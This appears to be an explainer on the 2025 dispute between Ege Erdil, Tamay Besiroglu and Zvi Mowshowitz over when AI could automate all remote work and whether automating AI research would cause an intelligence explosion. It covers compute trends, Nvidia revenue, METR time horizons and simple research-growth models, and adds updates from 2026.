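# Zvi Mowshowitz's reply to Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu on AGI timelines and gradual takeoff

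## What Erdil, Besiroglu and Mowshowitz said in 2025

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches people at all kinds of tasks. Researchers disagree about when it will arrive and whether it would lead to a rapid burst of AI self-improvement or a broader change as one industry after another automates. On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in April 2025, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu said that AI able to do every remote job was about twenty years off. They doubted that better software alone would set off an intelligence explosion, yet they expected the economy to eventually grow ten times as fast as it does now. Within a week, Zvi Mowshowitz disagreed with most of this in *You Better Mechanize*, a post on his blog, *Don't Worry About the Vase*.

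### The people and the company

Erdil and Besiroglu came to AI through economics and forecasting. They met on a chat server for Metaculus, a forecasting site, when Besiroglu was a graduate student in economics at Cambridge and Erdil was studying computer science in Ankara. Besiroglu then moved to MIT, found it hard to hire people and expand projects there, and left to start Epoch AI with Jaime Sevilla and others shortly before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Epoch is a non-profit that measures trends in AI, such as the computing power used to train models, and uses those trends to make forecasts. Besiroglu later hired Erdil.

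On 17 April 2025, Erdil, Besiroglu and a third Epoch researcher, Matthew Barnett, announced Mechanize, a company that builds simulated workplaces for training AI. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) described environments in which an AI agent uses a computer, carries out long tasks with no clear test of success, coordinates with others and changes its priorities when it meets obstacles. The agent learns by reinforcement learning, in which it attempts a task and receives a score, and the training process makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The founders said they aimed to automate the entire economy. They measured the market by workers' total earnings, about $18 trillion a year in the United States and $60 trillion worldwide.

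Patel released the episode the same day and disclosed that he was an angel investor in Mechanize, his guests' company. He still spent much of the three hours arguing for earlier dates and faster change.

The launch annoyed many people who had relied on Epoch's work. TechCrunch's story, *Famed AI researcher launches controversial startup to replace all human workers everywhere* (2025), quoted an Epoch director who joked about getting "a comms crisis" as a birthday present. Mowshowitz called Epoch an AI safety organisation, while Besiroglu disputed that the founders had ever belonged to the AI safety community.

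Mowshowitz writes long surveys of AI news and fears where the technology is heading. In *Is o3 AGI?*, an interview recorded about a day after the launch, Labenz gives Mowshowitz's estimate of the chance that AI ends in catastrophe as 70%. This helps explain why the reply is so heated, since the date matters more to a forecaster who expects disaster from superintelligence than to one who expects mostly wealth.

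### The terms

Erdil's forecast is about the full automation of remote work, meaning AI that can do everything a remote worker does. This excludes physical tasks. When Erdil complained that he could not ask Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to pick up a cup and move it, Patel reminded him that they were discussing remote work. Erdil then changed his example to booking a flight, which he thought the computer-using agents of the time could not do properly. In this dispute, AGI usually means the same milestone. Mowshowitz described AGI to Labenz as something people could plug in wherever they had cognitive work to do.

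Superintelligence, a higher bar than AGI, means AI that is far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Mowshowitz compares the gap between superintelligence and humans to the gap between humans and other species.

Patel cited time horizons as evidence that the first milestone was close. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, had found that time horizons were doubling about every seven months. At that pace, the time horizon would grow from one hour to a full working day in under two years.

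The guests distrusted such results partly because of Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks hard for people are often easy for machines, and the reverse. Hardly anyone can multiply two 100-digit numbers in their head, but this was one of the first things computers mastered. Moving the cup is easy for people and hard for machines. Besiroglu argued that a person who excels at competitive programming is probably a good engineer too, but that the same inference is much weaker for a machine.

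Much of the argument is about computing power, or compute, which grows so quickly that people in the field count it in orders of magnitude, each a factor of ten. Besiroglu estimated that the largest training runs had grown by nine or ten orders of magnitude, a factor of one billion to ten billion, since AlexNet, the image-recognition network of 2012. Some of the world's compute is used to train and run finished models. Researchers use another part, called experimental compute, to test ideas.

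Whether a shortage of experimental compute can hold up progress depends on how complementary compute and research talent are, meaning how much a shortage of one limits what more of the other can achieve. Erdil gave the example of an army with excellent leadership but only a hundred soldiers. The leadership helps, but the army still can't achieve very much. A laboratory with a million automated researchers and a fixed stock of chips might be limited in the same way, but nobody has tested this.

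An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI improves AI, so that progress speeds up sharply. In the software-only version, also called a software-only singularity, better algorithms drive the loop while the stock of chips stays roughly fixed. Patel sketched how this might happen. Automated researchers would find ways to run copies of themselves on less compute, then use the freed compute to run more copies. The larger workforce would find further efficiency gains, while each experiment would also need less compute.

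Gradual takeoff is the rival view that AI will transform the world through automation and investment across many industries, rather than through a sudden jump inside one laboratory. Besiroglu said that talk of an intelligence explosion was like calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion", when changes in farming, transport, law, finance and cities mattered as well as engines. He and Erdil still expected gradual takeoff to be fast, with explosive economic growth of about 30% a year or more, against roughly 3% today. Growth of 30% would cut the time the economy takes to double from about 23 years to under three.

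### What the guests forecast

Patel asked both men when they expected a drop-in replacement for a remote worker. Erdil answered "around 2045" and said he meant "literally everything". Besiroglu, a little more bullish, told Patel to move Erdil's date earlier "by five years or by 20%", which gives 2040 or, with 20% taken off a twenty-year wait, 2041. Neither man gave a probability for his date.

The episode's title, which Longterm Wiki lists as "AGI is still 30 years away", does not match these numbers. The first chapter heading also gives 30 years. Patel used the same figure in the conversation, asking why full automation should take "another 30" years just after Erdil had said 2045.

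When Erdil and Barnett compared forecasts on Epoch's podcast in early 2025, Erdil gave "maybe 30 years" for AI able to do any job that could in principle be done remotely, down from forty in November 2023. Patel's title may echo that older number, though he has not said so. Taken at face value, Erdil's estimate had halved in about a year and a half, so 2045 may not be a settled view. Erdil returned to the question in an essay of 26 April 2025 and in later forecasts. In an essay on timelines that June, Patel (2025) wrote that some guests put AGI 20 years away and others two.

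The guests were less categorical about an intelligence explosion than Patel, who said in his introduction to the episode that they "don't think an intelligence explosion is plausible". Besiroglu granted that the logic of the feedback loop "seems fine". But he said that estimates of how much extra research effort speeds up software progress were "a bit ambiguous" about whether the loop would accelerate or merely keep up exponential growth, even before allowing for a shortage of experimental compute. He thought the evidence on that shortage was poor as well.

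Patel then asked how likely a software-only singularity would be if AGI did arrive in 2027. "Quite high," Besiroglu said, because AGI that early would have had to come mostly from better software, since there would have been little time to build more chips. Much of Erdil and Besiroglu's doubt about such a singularity therefore depends on their view that AGI will arrive late.

Their growth forecast was bolder. Erdil put it at 30% a year instead of 3%. He suggested China around the turn of the century as a guide to how such change would feel, though he noted that China had grown more slowly than that. He and Besiroglu did not say on Patel's podcast when this growth would happen. Erdil had said earlier, on Epoch's podcast, that even a couple of consecutive years of growth above 5% were about 35 years away, a few years after the date he then gave for the automation of remote work.

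Erdil and Besiroglu did not give a date for superintelligence. Besiroglu said he expected AI with superhuman abilities across the board but thought the concept was not very useful, because a system could beat people at everything and still be too slow or expensive to change much. Erdil added that, for someone improving a Go program, the human level is just another point on the curve of the program's increasing strength.

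### What Mowshowitz answered

*You Better Mechanize* appeared by 24 April 2025. It opens with the company's announcement and other people's reactions to it, then follows the podcast more or less in order, replying to claims along the way. Mowshowitz describes it as "in large part a collection of mini-rants" and advises most readers to skip most of it. He also credits the guests with "many excellent points". Many of his objections are only a sentence or two long and include no data, so it is easier to tell where he disagrees than who is right.

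Erdil and Mowshowitz first disagreed over extrapolation. Erdil said that no trend line leads to a date for full automation. He argued that AI had automated only a tiny share of the economy, and that extending that trend would put full automation centuries away, which he did not believe either. "You can absolutely extrapolate," Mowshowitz replied. He likened the argument to pointing out how few Covid cases there were in February 2020, when the number was growing exponentially.

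Mowshowitz objects more angrily to Besiroglu's argument that good reasoning is not what mainly holds back growth, and that new technology also needs capital, supply chains and customers. He agrees that other bottlenecks exist but thinks reasoning is a huge one, and asks how anyone upgrades a supply chain without it. He writes that good reasoning may be "the only thing that ever does" remove a bottleneck.

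Mowshowitz is impatient with the 2045 date in his post but never gives one of his own. His other statements from 2025 are more cautious than the post's tone. In the interview with Labenz, he said that o3, OpenAI's new reasoning model, was "obviously not AGI", and when asked whether AI had begun improving itself, he answered "mostly no". In June, Patel argued that AGI was not imminent because models could not learn on the job as people do. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, Mowshowitz described himself as "less skeptical" on many of the particular points.

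Mowshowitz (2025) stated his view most clearly on 9 September, in *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI*. He called AGI within years rather than decades "a very real possibility", but treated full AGI in 2026 as effectively impossible. He thought it was a large mistake to say that AGI almost certainly would not come within five years, and an equally large one to say that it almost certainly would come within fifteen. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of current AI methods, had forecast AGI in eight to fifteen years, or 2033 to 2040, and Mowshowitz called this "highly reasonable" in the same post. The far end of that range is Besiroglu's date.

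The year 2045 is within the range Mowshowitz allowed for. But he objects to treating AGI as very unlikely in the next ten years, and he thinks even the Marcus forecast should prompt urgent preparation.

### Where they agree, and what the reply changes

Mowshowitz, Erdil and Besiroglu all expect AI to transform the economy. Mowshowitz finds it strange that Erdil and Besiroglu spend an hour on the limits of AI and then forecast 30% growth, but he doesn't think the figure is too high. He praises Erdil for pointing out that economists often answer a claim about the rate of growth with an objection about the eventual level. He writes that everyone, himself included, regards the intelligence explosion as "an empirical numbers question". The answer depends on how fast AI can improve its own algorithms without waiting for more chips. He also notes Besiroglu's answer about 2027, and concludes that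 the disagreement over the explosion mostly follows from a more basic one over how much progress toward AGI depends on compute.

One of Mowshowitz's restatements changes Erdil and Besiroglu's position. Early in the post he writes that "the Mechanize folks" think "we are not looking at ASI [artificial superintelligence] until 2045". Later he correctly reports their forecast as 2040 to 2045 for a remote worker that can do everything, and adds that this "probably means ASI shortly thereafter".

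Mowshowitz added that premise himself. He told Labenz that people would direct AGI at making itself smarter, with no limit "until physics gets in the way". If so, the two milestones nearly coincide and the slip hardly matters. But Erdil and Besiroglu doubted that the first would lead quickly to the second, and a reader who knows only the early passage would miss that disagreement.

The phrase "Mechanize folks" also includes Barnett, whose timelines were shorter. He had said on Epoch's podcast that the capabilities needed for explosive growth were 10 to 15 years away, perhaps less.

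| Question | Erdil and Besiroglu | Mowshowitz |
|---|---|---|
| When will AI be able to do all remote work? | Around 2045 for Erdil, about 2040 for Besiroglu | No single date; quite possibly within years, with wide uncertainty |
| Will automating AI research cause an intelligence explosion? | Doubtful from software alone, but quite likely if AGI came as early as 2027 | An empirical question; he expects superintelligence soon after AGI |
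| How will AI transform the economy? | Growth of 30% a year or more, through automation and investment across many industries | Chiefly through greater intelligence, which helps to remove the other bottlenecks |

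## When AI could do all remote work

The forecast of 2040 to 2045 depends on how many abilities AI still lacks and how quickly developers can add them. Besiroglu estimated both from the history of computing power. Erdil made a separate estimate from the sales of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. That estimate can now be compared with nineteen months of new figures.

### The compute argument

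On Patel's podcast, Besiroglu counted the major abilities that AI had gained in about ten years. Systems mastered complex games such as Go and Dota between 2015 and 2020, then gained sophisticated language, and then abstract reasoning, together with coding and perhaps mathematics. That is about one ability every three years. The compute used in the largest training runs grew by nine or ten orders of magnitude over roughly the same period, or about three orders of magnitude per ability.

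Besiroglu then suggested that AI still lacked three abilities a remote worker would need: coherence over very long tasks, the ability to act autonomously, and a human-like grasp of images and sound as well as text. If each took as much additional compute as earlier abilities had, the three would require another nine orders of magnitude. He thought compute could grow by only three or four before data centres, power supply and chip factories took up a sizeable share of world output. That would be enough for one more ability at the old pace, and the rest would come more slowly.

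Three abilities are weak evidence for a rate. The count also depends on what qualifies as major. If coding and mathematics were counted separately, each ability would appear to have required less compute. Patel objected that some abilities had needed very little extra compute. Turning a language model into a competent chatbot took about 1% more, and reasoning seemed to have taken a similarly small amount, so agency might too. Besiroglu replied that reasoning appears to need so little only because developers had already built the large models it depends on. In 2015 they would first have had to solve all the problems involved in building those models.

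Mowshowitz answered that raw compute is only part of what is growing. He said developers were also getting more out of each chip and finding new training methods and better scaffolding, the software around a model that helps it use tools and keep track of a long task. AI was already speeding up their work, too. This is a fair objection to a rule that counts only compute, but he did not estimate how much of the lost compute growth these improvements could replace. Erdil and Besiroglu think finding better algorithms also takes a lot of compute, which is why they doubt a software-only explosion would bring the date forward.

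Mowshowitz's comparison with early Covid cases is less effective, because Erdil had mentioned the tiny share of work now automated but rejected it as a guide. In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, published six weeks before the podcast, Erdil (2025) criticised forecasters who extrapolate from what AI can already do. He reproduced a 2016 table of important AI capabilities that had no entry for programming, mathematics or image generation. He instead asked how much compute it might take to find an algorithm as good as the brain's, which gave about a 20% chance of human-level AI by 2030. He halved that to allow for errors in the model, then said the true figure should be significantly above 10%, because developers could make up for a worse algorithm with more compute.

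Erdil and Mowshowitz agree that a small share today is weak evidence of what the share will be in ten years. The harder problem is choosing what to extrapolate. Epidemiologists in February 2020 could use Covid case counts, but AI forecasters have no agreed measure of progress towards full automation.

### Nvidia's revenue as a measure

Erdil proposed Nvidia's revenue as a measure on 26 April 2025, after Mowshowitz's post had appeared. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) called revenue trends probably the most reliable to look at, and chose Nvidia's because the company publishes quarterly accounts and sells to both AI laboratories and large technology companies.

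Erdil first estimated the revenue that would correspond to full automation of remote work. Labour receives about 60% of US output, and jobs that people can do from home account for 46% of US wages, or about $7.4 trillion a year. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so he multiplied by four to get about $30 trillion. He lowered this to $20 trillion because most other countries have a smaller share of remote jobs.

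If Nvidia's revenue kept growing at a constant percentage rate, it would reach $20 trillion in seven or eight years. Erdil expected it to slow down, because internet companies' revenue had doubled every year in the 1990s but grown ten times more slowly after the dotcom boom. Since early 2023, Nvidia's annualised revenue had risen by a roughly constant $20 billion each quarter. At that pace, reaching $20 trillion would take centuries, which he thought far too pessimistic. He chose a path between the two, with the growth rate falling by about 30% each time revenue doubles, and arrived at a median of 20 years. He put the chance of full automation within ten years at about 30%.

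A simple calculation shows how much the slowdown matters. Suppose revenue starts at $156 billion a year, close to Nvidia's rate of sales in early 2025. Seven doublings bring it to $20 trillion. If the first takes one year and the growth rate then falls by a fraction *f* after each doubling, the total time in years is

1 + 1/(1 − *f*) + 1/(1 − *f*)² + … + 1/(1 − *f*)⁶

| Fall in growth rate per doubling | Years to reach $20 trillion |
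|---|---|
| None | 7 |
| 10% | 10 |
| 20% | 15 |
| 30% | 26 |
| 50% (straight-line growth) | 127 |

With a 30% fall, the last doubling alone takes eight and a half years. The total is longer than Erdil's 20 years, but would match it if the first doubling took nine months. Erdil wrote that the exact figure was not "load-bearing" and that any slowdown would still imply a wait of several decades. But a 10% fall gives a total of ten years, and it takes a fall of about 25% to reach 20.

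Erdil reached a similar date by comparing chips with brains. He estimated that a human brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, which comes to roughly 10²⁵ for everyone alive. If chips keep getting cheaper at the present rate, in twenty years $10 trillion a year would buy about ten times that much. At the end of 2024, all of Nvidia's data-centre chips matched only about four million brains. He assumed that AI would at first need at least as much compute as the workers it replaced, since its advantage shrinks on tasks that brains do well. By his estimate, computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic and a thousand times faster at translation, but less than ten times faster at the online research that AI agents had begun to do. His assumption about compute is a guess about software that does not yet exist, and Erdil himself said it was unclear whether AI would be more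 or less efficient than brains.

The revenue forecast is easier to check. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, up 103% from $57.0 billion a year earlier. That is an annual rate of $463 billion, about $235 billion more than a year earlier. The straight line Erdil described would have added $80 billion.

But he had already rejected the straight line, and the other two paths are still close together. Starting from $156 billion in early 2025, revenue would have reached about $525 billion by October 2026 if it had doubled every year, and about $450 billion with the 30% slowdown. The second figure is closer to the actual one. But on the slowing path, growth should by now have dropped to about 62% a year, and Nvidia has just grown by 103%. The company expects growth of about 75% in its next financial year, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises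 Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026). That would be a slowdown of roughly a fifth in less than one doubling, not far from what Erdil assumed.

Even a perfect forecast of chip revenue would not give the date, because revenue measures what customers pay for chips, not the work the chips do. A laboratory may buy chips to train its next model, or to meet expected demand that never comes. The $20 trillion threshold also rests on the assumption that replacing a worker costs about as much in chips as it saves in wages. If AI did the same work for a tenth of the cost, full automation could arrive at much lower revenue. On the podcast, Besiroglu said he would change his mind a good deal if OpenAI earned something like $500 billion a year. Nvidia's revenue is now close to that, but it measures spending on hardware by AI companies and others, while Besiroglu was talking about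 what customers pay for AI.

### Tasks and whole jobs

Patel asked how much it would matter if AI could book a flight by the end of 2026. Erdil expected that by the end of 2025 and thought it would matter little, because booking flights is only a small part of even a travel agent's job. When Patel said that other computer work consists of similar steps, Erdil compared this to saying that everything people do is moving parts of their bodies. Each movement is simple, but combining them is hard.

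Mowshowitz took up the example of a travel agent. He had o3 divide the job into six parts, found its forecasts "oddly conservative" and gave his own.

| Part of the job | Mowshowitz's estimate in April 2025 |
|---|---|
| Connecting the data from different booking systems | Solved by the end of 2025 "if anyone cares" |
| Searching for the best itinerary | Basically solved already; superhuman by the end of 2025 |
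| Finding out what the client wants | Above the human level already, with a little work |
| Paying, and following the rules | 2026 at the latest, "if you cared" |
| Handling changes and disruptions during a trip | AI far ahead on availability; the rest depends on negotiation |
| Negotiating with people | No date; probably not that hard, except at the very top |

Nearly all the forecast dates have passed, but the forecasts are hard to score. Mowshowitz did not say how many errors an agent could make and still count as having solved its part. Two of the dates also apply only if somebody bothers to build the product, so the lack of a product would not refute them.

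More recently, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real office tasks from Epoch. The six included the two models that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities, but none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. This fits Erdil's view that a model can score well on separate tests and still perform poorly on a job, although the work of one research organisation is a small sample.

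Mowshowitz's main objection was that success on different subtasks is probably highly correlated, so an AI that can do some of them will soon do the others. This greatly affects the date when AI could do all remote work. Suppose there is a 90% chance, for each of the six parts, that AI can do it by a certain year. The probability that AI can do all six by then is only 53% if the chances are independent, but stays near 90% if the abilities arrive together.

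He added that AI can remove most jobs in an occupation without mastering every task. If it does 90% of the work of ten people, the firm can keep one person to do the rest and lay off nine, or keep two and produce twice as much. This is a good argument about employment, but Erdil's date is for "literally everything". A world with one travel agent left for every ten today would not have reached that milestone, so both men could be right.

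### Moravec's paradox and unseen games

Besiroglu used Moravec's paradox to explain why the abilities might not arrive together. Evolution has had hundreds of millions of years to improve movement and perception, but perhaps only 100,000 to improve advanced language and almost none to improve chess. So people are far from the limit at the newer skills, and machines overtake them quickly. The skills AI still lacks are more likely to be old ones, for which people have very good algorithms.

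Mowshowitz accepted much of this. He wrote that people have the same amount of compute whichever task they do, so their advantage at the older skills must come from better algorithms. Erdil had said much the same in March. They disagree about how long AI developers will need to find algorithms that good, and the paradox alone isn't enough to estimate the number of years.

Erdil went further and said that giving AI the abilities of animals might be enough for AGI. He argued that animals already have sophisticated senses and movement and can pursue long-term goals, and that people pulled ahead largely because language and culture let them learn from one another. Mowshowitz disagreed, and asked why anyone who believed this would be sceptical that AGI would come soon, given the progress in robots and computer vision. But Erdil was saying that these abilities are the hard part, so needing only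 a few of them is no reason to expect AGI soon. Mowshowitz then called it absurd to say that only culture and imitation set people apart from animals. He made a stronger point next, which was that even if this were true, AI would not face the limits that culture helps people overcome. People die and can pass on only a little of what they know, while AI systems can copy their knowledge exactly.

The guests also proposed video games as a test. Erdil said AI seemed "very far" from being able to download a newly released game from Steam, the online games store, and play it. Patel mentioned that Claude was playing Pokémon without special training. Erdil replied that Claude could explain how to get through a cave called Mount Moon and still get stuck there for 48 hours. Besiroglu said it would be a "substantial update" if AI could finish an arbitrary game that was too new to have tutorials in its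 training data. Mowshowitz thought AI was not that far from playing unseen turn-based games, though real-time games might take a bit longer.

Mowshowitz's account of what Besiroglu said about agency is only partly accurate. He wrote that the guests expect developers to "unlock agency in 3-5 years", after which the answer would seem simple. Besiroglu had said that agency "might be easy" in the way reasoning was, meaning that in three or five years "or whatever" people might look back and find the solution fairly simple. He added that reaching it might have been very difficult and required years of innovation, better hardware and more scaling. Mowshowitz turned a loose remark about hindsight into a forecast and left out the difficulties. Mowshowitz's follow-up question is still a good one. If competent agents did arrive by 2030, Besiroglu would need to explain what takes the other ten years,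 and his list of missing abilities is only a partial answer.

### Time horizons and Erdil's newer forecast

The time horizons Patel cited came from a study by Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) at METR. They timed skilled people on mostly software and research tasks, then had AI models attempt the same tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model of early 2025, had a time horizon of about 50 minutes.

Progress has since been faster than the seven-month doubling that Patel quoted. METR's plot later showed the time horizon doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At that rate it grows eightfold in a year, instead of about threefold. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated the measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They added some tasks that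 would take people far longer than the original ones and others that are more open-ended, and reported that the models' abilities are getting harder to measure.

The growth rate of AI time horizons is better established than their length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated METR's results to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A measured horizon of 10 hours could then mean a true horizon of anywhere from about 4 to 23 hours.

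Some doublings are also harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes the early part of the trend less impressive, but the best models passed that range some time ago, and their progress has sped up since.

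On the podcast, Erdil objected that METR's tasks had to be compact and clearly scored, while real research is vague and messy. The November update includes tasks that call for judgement, such as designing new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers then scored. According to Newsroom America, the researchers found none of the designs useful, and models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Models' judgement lags behind their coding, as Erdil and Besiroglu would expect, but it is improving, as Mowshowitz would expect.

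Time horizons extrapolated from METR's results may be much longer than the tasks models complete in actual work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared such estimates with the length of task that models complete inside AI companies. At a success rate of 80%, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam criticizes the extrapolation, not METR's measurements, but anyone who uses time horizons to predict when remote work will be automated has to extrapolate in much the same way.

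Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, gives Erdil's median for "full automation" as 2040, five years earlier than his April 2025 median for remote work. The summary does not say whether "full automation" covers only remote work. If it also includes physical jobs, Erdil's date for remote work has moved earlier by more than five years.

Erdil's forecasts for 2027 show a larger shift. Now a researcher at Google DeepMind, he expects AI by then to beat any video game on Steam and to control robots that do simple chores, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. In 2025 he thought the video game milestone was very far off. If AI can also beat games too new to appear in its training data, it will pass Besiroglu's test.

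## Whether automating AI research would cause an intelligence explosion

On the April 2025 podcast, Patel suggested that developers could set off an intelligence explosion by automating only AI research, long before AI can do every remote job. Erdil's date of 2045 could then be much too late, even if he was right about ordinary office work. Erdil replied that research is harder to automate than people think and depends heavily on compute.

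### How the loop works

Patel's loop depends on AI becoming cheaper to run. Patel compared the original GPT-4 with GPT-4o, and Besiroglu estimated that the same capability had become perhaps a hundred times cheaper. After a similar drop in cost, a laboratory could run a hundred times as many automated researchers on the same chips. They could do much of their work in parallel, because AI improves through better low-level code and training environments as well as through new designs.

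Whether the loop speeds up depends on two opposing effects that economists have found in other kinds of research. Past discoveries make researchers more productive, but people make the easy discoveries first, so later ones take more work. In a simple model, *A* is the efficiency of AI software, *R* is research effort, and the percentage growth rate of *A* is proportional to

*R*^λ · *A*^(−β)

Here λ measures how much extra effort speeds up progress, and β measures how quickly progress gets harder as the software improves. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling *A* doubles the number of AI researchers, so *R* rises in proportion to *A*. The growth rate is then proportional to *A*^(λ−β), so it rises only if λ/β is greater than 1.

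Suppose λ is 0.6 and the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months. If β is 0.4, the next two doublings take about 10.4 and 9.1 months. If β is 0.8, they take about 13.8 and 15.8 months. If λ and β are equal, every doubling takes 12 months, which is ordinary exponential growth. Besiroglu and colleagues had estimated the returns to research effort for image recognition, language models and several kinds of traditional software. He called the results ambiguous, meaning that they did not settle whether the ratio is above or below 1.

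Even a ratio above 1 may not produce the most extreme kind of explosion. With β at 0.4, doubling times shrink so quickly that the model reaches infinite efficiency in less than eight years. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that such growth is possible only if the time needed for each pass through the loop rapidly approaches zero. That condition is hard to meet because training and testing a new AI model takes time. But the paper also describes growth that is faster than exponential and never becomes infinite.

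### Whether chips would hold up research

So far the model leaves out experiments, which need chips. Let *L* be research labour and *C* the compute available for experiments, both starting at 1. If chips are a hard limit, research effort might follow

*R* = 1/(0.5/*L* + 0.5/*C*)

If they are a softer limit, it might follow

*R* = √(*L*·*C*)

| Research labour, with compute fixed | Research effort with a hard limit | Research effort with a soft limit |
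|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 32 |

With the hard limit, effort can at most double, so growth must eventually slow whatever the value of λ. With the soft limit, effort rises with the square root of labour, so the loop accelerates only if λ/β exceeds 2.

Patel replied that researchers need experiments, not compute itself, and that better software reduces the compute each experiment needs. If labour rises a thousandfold and each experiment needs a tenth as much compute, *C* in effect rises to 10, and research effort rises about twentyfold even with the hard limit. This assumes that researchers can learn as much from experiments that use less compute. Erdil doubted this. He thought that researchers 10 or 15 years earlier would probably not even have conceived of the right innovations to look for, because they had much less compute to learn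 from.

Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that Erdil seemed to conflate complements with bottlenecks. Labour and compute are complements in both formulas, but only the formula with a hard limit caps what more effort can achieve. Erdil did ask the right question: how many orders of magnitude could software improve before a shortage of compute limited progress?

The guests had only indirect evidence on this question. Besiroglu said that traditional software had improved by about 30% a year, roughly as fast as hardware. Progress in AI software sped up in the deep learning era, just as developers began using much more compute. He added that important innovations tend to come from laboratories with many chips, and that several of these innovations made better use of chips. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, made it easier to do calculations in parallel.

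Patel replied that two trends can rise together without one causing the other. He pointed out that OpenAI had overtaken Google DeepMind with much less compute. Erdil answered that either input can be the bottleneck, so a well-run laboratory can beat one that wastes its chips. This is a good answer, but it makes the theory harder to test, because a win by either laboratory would fit it.

Patel's best evidence was a survey by Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the researchers behind the AI 2027 scenario. Kokotajlo had asked AI researchers how much they would slow down with one thirtieth of their compute, and they said they would make about a third of their usual progress. If progress is proportional to research effort, the hard limit predicts about 6% of normal progress and the soft limit 18%. The researchers' answer therefore suggests that compute matters less than either formula implies. (Patel then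 restated the result as a tenth of the compute costing a third of the progress, which is a different and more favourable finding.)

But the researchers were guessing, and only about their own work. Erdil noted that one researcher with few chips still benefits from the discoveries of others who have plenty, which would not be true if the whole industry had only a thirtieth of its chips. Besiroglu said that some laboratories give their training teams different amounts of compute and staff, but he knew of no published results. Even such results might not help much, because laboratories rarely let labour and compute get far out of balance.

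### Automating part of the work

Mowshowitz complained that Erdil and Besiroglu seemed to think it was no big deal if AI could automate 50%, 90% or 98% of research tasks while people did the rest. If the remaining tasks take people as long as before, automating half the tasks can at most double output per human hour. Automating 90% can raise it up to tenfold, and 98% up to fiftyfold, so there could be large gains well before full automation.

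Erdil asked what fraction of a researcher's skills AI had, and thought it was small. He had not said that AI needed every skill before it could help. The shortage of chips also makes partial automation less useful. If compute is fixed, a fiftyfold increase in labour raises research effort about sevenfold under the soft limit and less than twofold under the hard limit.

Anthropic has since provided some figures on partial automation. Its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. The calculation assumes that the new code is as good as the old and no wordier. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with the conclusion.

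Mowshowitz did not estimate λ/β or how far research could go without more chips. He mentioned the arguments from diminishing returns and from the need for experiments but answered neither. His post identifies gaps in the guests' case against an intelligence explosion more convincingly than it shows that they were wrong.

### Why an early AGI would change the odds

Besiroglu doubted a software-only intelligence explosion but thought one quite likely if AGI arrived by 2027. These views are consistent. Suppose there is a 10% chance that progress depends mostly on better software and a 90% chance that it depends mostly on more compute. Suppose also that AGI has a 20% chance of arriving by 2027 in the first case but only a 0.5% chance in the second. AGI arriving by 2027 would then raise the probability that progress depends mostly on software from 10% to 82%. The numbers are invented, but they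 follow Besiroglu's reasoning about how few chips could be built by then.

Mowshowitz inferred from this argument that if progress depends mostly on compute, AGI comes later, and the step from AGI to superintelligence also has to wait for more chips. So before AGI arrives, it should be possible to learn something about an intelligence explosion by checking whether AI research speeds up faster than the supply of chips can explain.

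### Creativity and AI's mathematical results

The guests also doubted that AI could do original research. Besiroglu said reasoning models were good at solving well-defined mathematical problems but not at inventing concepts or judging which directions were worth pursuing. Erdil had never seen one produce a concept that seemed even slightly interesting to a mathematician. Given how much the models knew, he found it remarkable that they had not even made an interesting connection between two fields. Patel objected that reasoning models had existed for only six months, but Besiroglu thought that was long enough.

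AI has since made many such connections. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, describes hundreds of important results that AI found largely by combining ideas from different areas. The most famous is OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about the equations of fluid flow, which took 88 hours. Erdil's remark about missing connections was a fair description of the models of early 2025, but not of later ones.

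His point about concepts has held up better. AI has made most of its progress on proofs and counterexamples, where answers can be checked. Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees "very little evidence that they can ask powerful questions" or open up new fields. Patel accepts this but thinks it matters less for AI research than for mathematics. Mathematicians want to understand, and a new concept may be worth more to them than a long list of proofs. AI laboratories mostly want changes that make training cheaper or the model better, and they can test for those directly.

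One objection is that someone still has to decide what to measure. In Patel (2026), *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Cindy Wu argues that most of the difficulty of building AGI lies in turning vague goals into measures that a model cannot game. Patel answers that some measures of general ability already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Another could be how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game.

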